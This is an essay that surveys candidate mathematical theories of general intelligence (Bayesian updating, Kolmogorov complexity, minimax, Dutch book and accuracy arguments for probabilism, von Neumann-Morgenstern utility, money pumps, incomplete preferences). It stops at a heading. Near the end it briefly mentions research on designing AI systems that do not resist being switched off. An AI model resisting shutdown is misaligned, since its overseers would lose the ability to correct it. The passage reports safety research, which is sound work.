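# Whether general intelligence has a simple mathematical theory: probability, utility, AIXI and reflective oracles

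## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including tasks nobody prepared for. People who study it disagree about whether it has a short theory, like the laws of electromagnetism, which fit on one page, or whether it is more like contract law or the liver, for which nobody expects a theory that short. Some think a short mathematical statement fixes how an intelligent system should form beliefs, choose actions and learn. Others think intelligence is a large collection of separate methods for different kinds of problem, with no short description of the whole. *How Intelligible is Intelligence* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) describes the choice as one between simple general principles, like those in physics, and a conglomerate of special-case solutions.

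The dispute has lasted partly because the candidates for such a theory are real mathematics, with theorems proved about each of them. Probability theory gives rules for belief, and utility theory gives rules for consistent choice. AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter, is an agent that maximizes its expected reward across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer program can carry out the calculation that defines it. Whether that makes it a foundation or a curiosity depends on what one wants a theory for. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many current disputes about AI to a split between researchers who see progress towards one universal capacity and others who look at the same performance curves and see separate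 gains on separate tasks.

Hutter and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy lean towards the view that intelligence has a compact theory. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, is somewhere between them and the sceptics. Richard Ngo was the best-known sceptic in 2018, the year he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view he doubted, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. In a comment under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" and that he now endorses something very close to that view.

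### Agents, environments and beliefs

Most of the candidate theories start with an agent and an environment that take turns. At step t the agent produces an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The sequence so far, a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂…, is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, from the history. The theories model the *environment* as a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's next action.

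A thermostat and a person looking for work both fit this picture. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) acknowledges that a picture this broad is only a framework, because it leaves open which policies are good.

Comparing policies requires *expected value*, the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 3. A policy's expected total reward is the average total reward over all the histories that the policy and the environment could produce together in a fixed number of steps, with each history weighted by its probability. If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, the best policy can be defined exactly as the one with the highest expected total reward.

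Usually the agent does not know them. It has several hypotheses about the environment and must weigh them. The *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before seeing any data, and the *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the prior probability of "two-headed" is 1 in 100. The probability of seven heads in a row is 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/128 if it is fair. After seven heads in a row, the rule raises the probability of "two-headed" from 1% to about 56%.

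Bayes' rule does not supply the prior probability of 1 in 100. A theory of general intelligence built on the rule must therefore explain where priors come from, and the usual proposal is to give simpler hypotheses higher priors. This requires a measure of simplicity, which comes from the theory of computation.

### Computation and description length

A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of instructions, a tape of unlimited length, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can imitate any other when given a description of it on the tape. An ordinary programming language can do the same, except that real computers have finite memory. Here, "program" means an input to some fixed universal machine.

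A quantity is *computable* if some program always halts with the right answer, or, for a real number, with the answer to any requested precision. Many well-defined quantities are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicted, so the test would be wrong about that program.

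A weaker property, limit computability, matters a good deal for AIXI and its relatives. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of answers that converges to the right one, even if nobody can tell in general when the answers have settled. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can answer "never stops", run the program in question, and switch to "stops" if it does. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but while it is still "never stops", an observer cannot in general know whether it is final, however long they wait.

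The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million zeros has tiny complexity compared with its length, because a program can print it with one short loop. For a record of a million coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly little more than an instruction to print the string, followed by the string itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that short.

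Changing the universal machine changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, because a program for one machine will run on another if preceded by an interpreter. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but it is limit computable. One can run all programs in parallel and keep the length of the shortest one that has produced the string so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but one cannot in general tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running.

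### Three claims under one word

People who say that intelligence has a simple theory may mean quite different things. According to the wiki page on *Something like realism about rationality*, the title is hedged because the participants disagree even about what they disagree about. Separating three claims clears up much of the confusion.

The *claim about ideals* is that a short mathematical statement can specify what a reasoner with unlimited computation should believe and do. The *claim about limited reasoners* is that a short mathematical statement can also specify how to reason well with limited computation. The *claim about actual systems* is that brains and capable AI systems contain or approximate the structure that such a statement describes.

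The three claims call for different evidence. To defend the claim about ideals, one has to write the statement down, prove things about it and argue that the "should" in it is right. For the claim about limited reasoners, the evidence is efficient algorithms or proofs that none exist. The claim about actual systems is empirical, so testing it requires looking inside brains and trained networks, or at least measuring their behaviour closely. It also depends on the other two claims, since there must be a statement for the systems to approximate.

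Hutter accepts the claim about ideals but not a strong version of the claim about actual systems, at least for people. He asserts that ideal rational behaviour has a complete formal definition, and in the same passage expects any model of human intelligence to be messy. Kosoy wants more from a theory. Her survey *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and lists as unsolved problems both the limits on real agents' computation and the lack of a theory that could identify which systems in the world are agents and of what kind. These correspond fairly closely to the claims about limited reasoners and about actual systems.

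Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, is a useful case because he seems to pull in two directions. A commenter under Altair's post quotes him as expecting the first minds humanity makes to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess". Yet *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence is intelligible in principle, while comparing today's AI to alchemy. There is no contradiction in this. One can think that a science of minds is possible and that the minds people are about to build will be a jumble. (An intelligible subject need not have a short theory either: chemistry is intelligible, and its textbooks are long.)

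Oldenburg and colleagues define realism as the belief that one universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Someone could accept every theorem about AIXI and still reject all three claims.

### Chess

Chess shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. The claim about ideals is true for chess, because perfect play has a short and undisputed definition. A procedure called *minimax* gives every finished game a value for White: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards. If it is White's turn, the value of a position is the highest value among the positions White can move to. If it is Black's turn, it is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to. A perfect player always moves to a position with the same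 value as the current one. Apart from the rules of chess, the procedure takes a few lines to write. The drawing rules eventually end every game, so the backward calculation reaches an answer for every position.

No computer can run the full minimax calculation from the opening position, because each move multiplies the number of continuations. A practical program has to stop the search at some depth and estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Much of a strong program's skill comes from these estimates, which many modern engines get from a neural network trained on a vast number of positions. The rest of that skill comes from rules for deciding which moves to search more deeply and which to skip, memory of positions already examined, and tables of exactly solved endgames. Minimax specifies none of this, but it still organizes much of it, since many engines run a recognizable minimax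 search over the part of the game they can reach. Hutter cites heuristic approximations to minimax as an example of the top-down work he favours, which starts from a general principle and derives something usable from it.

So the claim about actual systems is partly true for engines of that type, because they contain the short structure along with a lot that it does not describe. Human grandmasters are a harder case. They look ahead along only a few lines, which they choose by a trained sense of what matters in a position, and minimax does not explain that sense.

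Minimax also leaves out how a particular opponent is likely to play. If a position is a draw under perfect play, minimax gives the same value, zero, to every move that keeps the draw. One of those moves may set a trap that most opponents fall into, while another leads to a dead position. That difference matters to a player who wants to win, and expressing it requires replacing the lowest value on Black's turns with an expected value over the moves this opponent is likely to make. "Perfect play" therefore includes an assumption about the environment, namely that the opponent always chooses the best reply. A definition of ideal behavior can be short and exact but still apply to a slightly different problem from the one someone faces.

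### Short definitions and fast algorithms

The chess example depends on the difference between defining an answer and finding it. We can't infer from a short definition how long or how fast the best algorithm will be. The prime factors of a number can be defined in one line, but nobody has published a fast method for finding them on an ordinary computer when the number is large. The halting problem also has a one-line definition, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. Sorting a list has a short definition and some very fast algorithms that are also short. The schoolbook method for multiplying matrices is a few nested loops, but the methods that are faster on very large matrices are longer and more complicated.

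Hutter (2016) writes in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* that his theory reduces all conceptual problems of AI to purely computational questions. Minimax did the same for chess, and chess programs still took decades of work. If intelligence is mostly a matter of getting good answers with little computation, the computational questions that remain are most of the subject.

One reply is to build the limits into the ideal. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that perfect rationality was the wrong foundation for AI because no agent can achieve it, and proposed *bounded optimality* instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for the machine it runs on and the tasks it faces. If a definition this short were enough, the claim about limited reasoners would already be true, but it would be nearly useless, because "pick the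 best program the machine can run" does not help anyone find that program. The claim is interesting only if it promises principles for constructing good programs, or at least recognizing them. Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, where one can work out the best program exactly. It is an open question whether the solutions to these small cases share a pattern that extends to large ones.

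Kolmogorov complexity does not help here because it ignores running time. A complete table of perfect chess moves would be too large for any memory on Earth, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because the rules plus minimax generate it. Intelligence could have a short description in this sense without that description helping anyone build or understand an intelligent machine.

### Short learning rules and what they learn

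A learning system has a rule for changing itself in response to experience, and it has what it has learned so far by that rule. The rule for training a neural network, which can fit on a page, is to measure the error and then adjust each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. What the network learns may include the grammar of many languages and the street plan of Lisbon, which no short theory will contain.

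Description length makes the relation fairly exact. The shortest description of a trained network is at most slightly longer than the training program (which includes the network's layout), the data and the record of any random choices combined, because anyone with those can rerun the training. When the data come from the world, they can account for nearly all of that length. But a chess network that learns only from games against itself can be reproduced from the rules of chess, the training program and the seed of a random number generator, so its description is short even though a list of its internal numbers would fill many books.

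Finding an enormous amount of detail in a trained network does not refute a short theory of learning, because the detail may come from the world rather than the learning method. A training rule that fits on one page does not show that intelligence has a simple theory either. Natural selection can also be stated briefly, yet it produced organs as complicated as the liver. A short rule can build a system that reasons by a few general principles or one that relies on thousands of unrelated tricks, and we have to examine the finished system to find out which.

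## Probability theory as a theory of belief

Of all the candidates, probability theory takes the least space to write down. As a theory of belief, it concerns beliefs that come in degrees, which philosophers call *credences*. A credence of 1 in a statement is certainty that it is true, a credence of 0 is certainty that it is false, and everything else falls in between. *Probabilism* is the doctrine that a rational person's credences at any one time obey the probability axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) states as two conditions:

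1. The credence in a logical truth is 1, and the credence in a contradiction is 0.
2. If A and B cannot both be true, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

Credences that obey both rules are *coherent*. Coherent credences in A and not-A add up to 1, and nobody should believe a statement more strongly than something it implies. Someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number breaks the rules.

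The same mathematics describes frequencies in long runs of dice rolls, where nobody disputes it. It is less obvious why degrees of confidence should obey it. There are three well-known arguments that they should, each starting from quite different premises.

### Sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. She regards 0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if A is true, and also for a bet that pays 1 if A is false. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one pays, so she gets 1 back and loses 0.20. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.

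The bookmaker can use the same trick whenever her credences violate the second axiom. If A and B can't both be true, and her credences are 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", the bookmaker sells her the first two bets for a total of 0.60 and buys the third from her for 0.50. The payouts cancel in every case, so she loses 0.10.

If a person's probabilities are coherent, no set of bets at her fair prices can lose money in every case. By her own probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero, so any set of them does too, but a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

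Ramsey gave the first version of the argument in *Truth and probability* (1931), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the book only in passing, and there has been considerable debate about what he meant to show. A common reconstruction has three premises. The first is that a credence of p in A makes p a fair price at which to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if A is true. The second is that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. The third is that credences that make a sure loss look fair are irrational.

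One objection is that people can decline to bet, and someone who never bets loses nothing by being incoherent. One reply is that almost every action under uncertainty has the structure of a bet. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey, recounts his example of a traveller at a crossroads. How far the traveller will go out of his way to check the route depends on how confident he is in it. Another reply is that incoherence is a fault even when it loses no money. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen suggests that believing P more strongly than "P or Q" is much the same kind of fault as believing P and disbelieving "P or Q", which is a fault of logic whether or not anyone loses money by it. On this reading, the bets only reveal the fault, which for the woman with two credences of 0.6 is that she is prepared to value a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1.20.

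The second reply is better, but it relies heavily on the premise about packages. Someone who says that her prices hold only for bets taken one at a time has not valued anything at 1.20. Her restriction sounds like an evasion when the stakes are small, but the premise that fair prices add up is quite close to the axiom that credences add up, which the argument was supposed to establish.

### Cox's theorem

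The physicist Richard Cox offered an argument in 1946 that does not mention bets at all. He started with an arbitrary scale for belief and asked what common sense requires of it. Write Bel(A | X) for the degree of belief in A given X. Cox's main premises were:

- Bel(A | X) is a real number.
- Bel(not-A | X) depends only on Bel(A | X), through some function S.
- Bel(A and B | X) depends only on Bel(A | X) and Bel(B | A and X), through some function F.

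He also assumed that F and S are smooth, and concluded that Bel must be probability, possibly on a different scale. For example, someone might report the square of every probability, so that a fair coin gets 0.25 for heads. These reports satisfy the premises, with F as multiplication and S(x) = (1 − √x)², and taking their square roots recovers the probabilities.

The central step of the proof concerns the belief in "A and B and C". Combining A and B first must give the same result as combining B and C first, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Cox showed that any smooth function that always satisfies this equation becomes multiplication when beliefs are put on a suitable scale.

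The two routes must agree only for values of x, y and z that the person's beliefs in some chain of statements actually take, and if there are finitely many possibilities, there are finitely many such values. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (1999) gave an example with 12 possibilities where this matters. He took ordinary probabilities and moved a tiny weight δ from one possibility to another, but only in some of the conditional beliefs. The premises above still hold, with a smooth F, but if the two routes had to agree for all values, (3 − δ)/19 would have to equal 3/19. No change of scale turns these beliefs into probabilities.

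There are several ways to repair the theorem. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded that Cox at one point explicitly assumed the equation for all values, though he thought this made the premises less appealing. He also proved versions that add endless coin tosses to the domain, or use a single scale of belief across many domains, so that the values fill in the gaps. These versions rule out any scale with only finitely many degrees of belief, and he did not find their premises natural. He thought probability had plenty of other justifications and did not recommend giving it up.

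*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) takes a different approach, which works directly on finite domains. Van Horn requires that logically equivalent statements be interchangeable, that defining a new symbol not change any existing plausibility, that irrelevant information not change any either, and that A be strictly less plausible than B if A implies B but B does not imply A. He does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. This improves on Cox, since a person may have no view about whether life on Mars is more likely than Peru winning the next World Cup. Van Horn proved that plausibilities must still correspond to fractions that obey the axioms of probability. If we list every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the basic statements, the plausibility of A given X corresponds to the number that make both A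 and X true, divided by the number that make X true.

Halpern found a gap in the argument, but the conclusion still holds up fairly well. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) report a different limit raised by Mark Colyvan, that the theorem depends on the law of the excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Van Horn's version also assumes classical logic.

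### Accuracy

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, thought the Dutch book argument showed at most that incoherence is imprudent, so he argued instead from the aim of believing what is true. He assumed that credences should be accurate, meaning high in truths and low in falsehoods, and that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must meet certain conditions. He also assumed that nobody should hold credences if some alternative is more accurate in every possible case. He then proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case.

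The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, is one such measure. It assigns 1 to a true statement and 0 to a false one, then averages the squared differences between these values and the credences. A lower score is better. The table compares two incoherent pairs with coherent pairs that score better. The second incoherent pair is Joyce's example.

| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
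|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 (incoherent) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (coherent) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 (incoherent) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (coherent) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The reason this always works is geometric. The two credences can be plotted as a point on a plane, where the perfect credences are at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false. The coherent pairs form the straight line between those two corners. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets the line at a point that is closer to both corners than the original point, by Pythagoras' theorem. If a point is already on the line, no other point is closer to both corners, because moving towards one means moving away from the other.

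The result depends on the measure. If we add up the differences without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a penalty of 1 in either case, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. In a race with three horses, coherent credences of 1/3 in each have a penalty of 4/3 whichever horse wins, while incoherent credences of zero in all three have a penalty of only 1. On this measure, someone with the coherent credences ought to switch to the incoherent ones.

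Defenders of the argument reply that plain differences are a bad measure because they reward exaggeration. Someone with credence 0.6 in a single statement expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 and only 0.40 if she reports 1. Under the Brier score, she expects to do best by reporting 0.6. Given some modest further assumptions, the theorem holds for every measure under which people expect to do best by reporting their actual credences. But it isn't obvious that someone who doubts the axioms should accept the restriction to such measures, because it amounts to guaranteeing that people with coherent credences never expect other credences to score better. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher argues that two of Joyce's six original conditions on measures are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

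Aaron Bronfman also objected that if several measures of accuracy are legitimate, the pair that beats someone's credences on one measure may not beat them on another. Joyce answered that a person can be irrational even if there is no particular replacement she ought to adopt. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew agrees, but thinks that another version of the objection survives.

### Updating

All three arguments concern credences held at one time. Someone might see the coin from the previous section land heads seven times in a row and still give "two-headed" its prior 1%. Her credences would be coherent before the tosses and also after them. The axioms, with the usual definition of conditional probability, P(H | D) = P(H and D) / P(D), imply that her credence in "two-headed" *given seven heads* was about 56% before the tosses. They don't require her to adopt that number once she has seen the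 heads. The rule that she should is called *conditionalization*, and Joyce set it aside as a matter of continuing debate.

Conditionalization has its own Dutch book argument, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) attributes to the philosopher David Lewis. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with a sure loss of two cents. A woman has credence 0.2 in E and credence 0.5 in S given E, but plans to move to 0.6 in S if she learns E. A bookmaker sells her, for $0.02, a bet that pays $0.10 if E is true. He also buys from her, for $0.50, a bet that pays $1 if S is true and is called off if E is false. If E is false, she loses the $0.02 she paid for the first bet. If E is true, she gains $0.08 on the first bet, but she now thinks $0.60 is a fair price for a bet on S, so he sells the second bet back to her at that price. She loses $0.10 on it,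 which again leaves her with a net loss of $0.02.

The bookmaker needs to know her plan in advance to choose which bets to offer. So the argument is against planning to break the rule, and it doesn't apply to someone who has no plan. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, adds that the theorems behind such arguments rest on non-trivial assumptions about what evidence the person might acquire. Another argument for the rule is based on accuracy. Judged by her present credences, a plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy of any plan.

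### What the axioms leave out

The axioms take only two lines to state, yet they apply to beliefs about anything, from card games to the age of the universe. They are this general because they constrain only how beliefs fit together. Someone who is certain that the Moon is made of cheese satisfies them, as long as his other credences are consistent with that belief and with each other.

Van Horn's theorem fixes the actual numbers, but only for a given premise. If all we know about 101 ravens is that each is either black or not, then exactly half of the colour assignments in which the first 100 are black make the last one black too. So after 100 black ravens, the plausibility that the next one is black is still 1/2, and someone who reasoned this way would learn nothing from experience. Van Horn's approach reasonably requires any background knowledge to go into the premise, but it leaves open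 what to assume about ravens before seeing any.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this way of counting and spent years looking for a better one. He hoped that the meanings of the words in a language would determine a single correct set of starting probabilities. As Van Horn recounts, he ended up with a whole family of them, one for each positive value of a number λ. If k of the n ravens seen so far are black, the credence that the next will be black is

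(k + λ/2) / (n + λ).

After 100 black ravens out of 100, the probability that the next raven is black is about 99% when λ is 2 and about 67% when λ is 200, and it approaches 1/2 as λ grows. All these priors are coherent, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one to another. Solomonoff's simplicity prior is an attempt to justify a particular choice.

The other omission is uncertainty about mathematics. The first axiom requires certainty in every logical truth, and nobody may believe a statement less than something that implies it, so a person who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. For example, arithmetic settles the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of π, so the only coherent credences that it is a 7 are 0 and 1, even though nobody has worked out the digit and a credence of 10% seems sensible.

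The three arguments don't help here, because they count only logically consistent cases as possible. If the digit is not a 7, someone who pays 0.10 for a bet that it is 7 is sure to lose, and a credence of 0 would be more accurate in every possible case. But a bookmaker would have to calculate the digit before exploiting her.

Checking a set of bets for a sure loss is hard even in simple logic. A commenter under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives an example with n statements, each of the form "p and not-q and r". Someone sells a bet on each statement for 1 that pays n + 1 if the statement is true. She takes in n altogether, so she is sure to lose exactly when it is logically necessary that at least one statement is true. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for every such list, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. In arithmetic, no program can be both certain of the axioms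 and coherent about every statement, because it would have to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

This barely weakens the claim about ideals, provided that "unlimited computation" includes answers that no program could compute, but it leaves a serious gap in the claim about limited reasoners. A mathematician who gives a conjecture 90% because it has held in every case she has checked is reasoning well, yet a proof or refutation would show that her 90% was incoherent. Logical induction is an attempt to specify what someone in her position should believe while the conjecture is unsettled.

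## Utility theory as a theory of choice

Two people who agree that the chance of rain is 30% can still disagree about whether to carry an umbrella, because one minds getting wet more than the other. The probability axioms constrain their beliefs about the rain. Utility theory concerns how beliefs and wants should combine into choices.

*Expected utility theory* says to choose the option with the highest expected *utility*, where utilities are numbers for how much the person choosing wants each outcome. These numbers can't simply be amounts of money, because most people would rather have a million for certain than a coin flip for 2.1 million, even though the flip pays 1.05 million on average, and few would call that a mistake. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave utilities a clear meaning by finding a way to construct them from a person's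 preferences between gambles.

### The theorem

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write pX + (1 − p)Y for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives in roughly this form:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the person prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
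- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y in her view, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, then she prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u.

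To see where the numbers come from, suppose that someone's best possible holiday is a week in Rome (A), her worst is a week at home (C), and a week at the coast (B) is in between. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. She can choose either the coast for certain or a lottery that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise. If p is close to 0 she takes the coast, and if it is close to 1 she takes the lottery. Independence implies that the lottery gets steadily better as p rises. Continuity rules out a jump from worse than the coast to better, and completeness rules out a range of p where she can't compare the two. So she is indifferent at exactly one value of p, and u(B) is set to that value, say 0.7.

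We can use the same method to value other lotteries, such as one that gives her the coast with probability 0.5 and home otherwise. The coast is as good to her as a 70% chance of Rome, so by independence we can replace it with that chance, leaving a 35% chance of Rome and a 65% chance of home. The original lottery's expected utility is also 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Every lottery over these holidays reduces to some chance of Rome, and that chance is its expected utility. The theorem therefore implies that she would choose a 40% chance of Rome over this lottery, even if nobody has ever asked her to compare them.

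The 0.7 only summarizes which gambles she would take, and does not mean that the coast gives her 70% of the pleasure of Rome. The zero and the unit are also arbitrary, as they are for temperature, because multiplying every utility by two or adding a million to each leaves all her choices the same. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that it is meaningless to ask how much utility someone has scored by the end of her life. The person who prefers a certain million to the coin flip also fits the theory. If getting nothing has utility 0 and getting 2.1 million has utility 1, her utility for one million is above 0.5.

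People often break the independence axiom. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, the first choice is between a million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of five million in the second. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11u(1m) to be greater than 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. One defence of the axiom is that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than just getting nothing. This makes the choices consistent with the axiom by describing the outcomes more finely, which causes problems later.

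Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption by constructing a person's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences (Elliott Thornley, *There are no coherence theorems*, 2023). If she would rather have a $100 prize depend on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin landing heads, she evidently thinks rain is more likely than heads. Comparisons with longer runs of coin tosses narrow down the probability she gives to rain. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility scale, makes her an expected utility maximizer. The method works only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If the prize were an umbrella, she might bet on rain just because that is when she would want one.

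### Paying to go in circles

Neither theorem justifies the axioms it starts from. The usual justification is a coherence argument called a *money pump*, which is the counterpart for preferences of the Dutch book argument for credences.

Suppose someone prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the one she prefers. She starts with an apple. She pays a trader a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. She now has the same apple and three fewer pennies, and since her preferences haven't changed, the trader can start again. This argument only rules out cyclic preferences. There are six ways to rank three foods from best to worst, and the trader can't exploit someone with any of these rankings in this way.

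People can waste things this way without a trader. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, his choices fit a single price per life, except for complications when a large project doesn't fit the remaining budget. He may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of a number. Utility theory, as most of its defenders use it, is likewise about behaviour and doesn't require anyone to have explicit utilities in mind.

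Some writers on AI have used such examples to argue for a much larger conclusion, that sufficiently capable agents must maximize expected utility. They reason that anyone who does not maximize expected utility will, in some situations, make choices that are worse by her own standards, and that sufficiently capable agents do not make such choices. Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, but notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. If the argument worked, it would take us from the claim about ideals to the claim about actual systems, and we could know something exact about a very capable mind without looking inside it.

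### Options that nobody can rank

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only credences. The closest candidate is the *complete class theorem* from statistics, which connects expected utility with policies that no other policy beats. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so completeness needs a separate argument, and Thornley thinks the arguments for it fail.

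Completeness requires that a person who prefers neither of two options be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that she may instead have what he calls a *preferential gap*, and he tells the two apart by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, even though she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

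A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for her egg, which she may accept because she doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers her the egg back for the album plus a dollar. If she accepts that too, she ends up with the egg and a dollar less than she started with. Unlike with the fruit, though, she doesn't prefer making either trade to refusing it. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has traded away the egg, she keeps the album rather than pay a dollar to get the egg back. This is consistent with her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley proves that this policy never makes someone act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do at each later step.

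The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, would reject the policy. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, so an egg she gave up an hour ago should not affect what she does now. This is plausible as a rule for rational people, but the argument about capable agents needs it to predict how they will behave. Thornley sees no reason to expect an agent to ignore its past when remembering it prevents losses. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences either.

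Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned the policy into a general rule for planning. At each step, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proved that an agent that looks ahead and follows this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even when uncertain about future events. Its preferences need not be complete, or even transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference.

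The rule might still fill in the gaps over time, if the options an agent has turned down limit its later choices so much that it ends up behaving as though it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it never preferred the hay. He also proved that when an agent meets options it didn't foresee, some gaps can close in practice, but never all of them. A commenter on his post objected that an agent that picks a plan arbitrarily and sticks to it acts from then on as if its preferences were complete. This objection matters for Thornley's project of using preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off, because the project depends more on what a system does than on which plans it originally found acceptable.

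### The pizza committee

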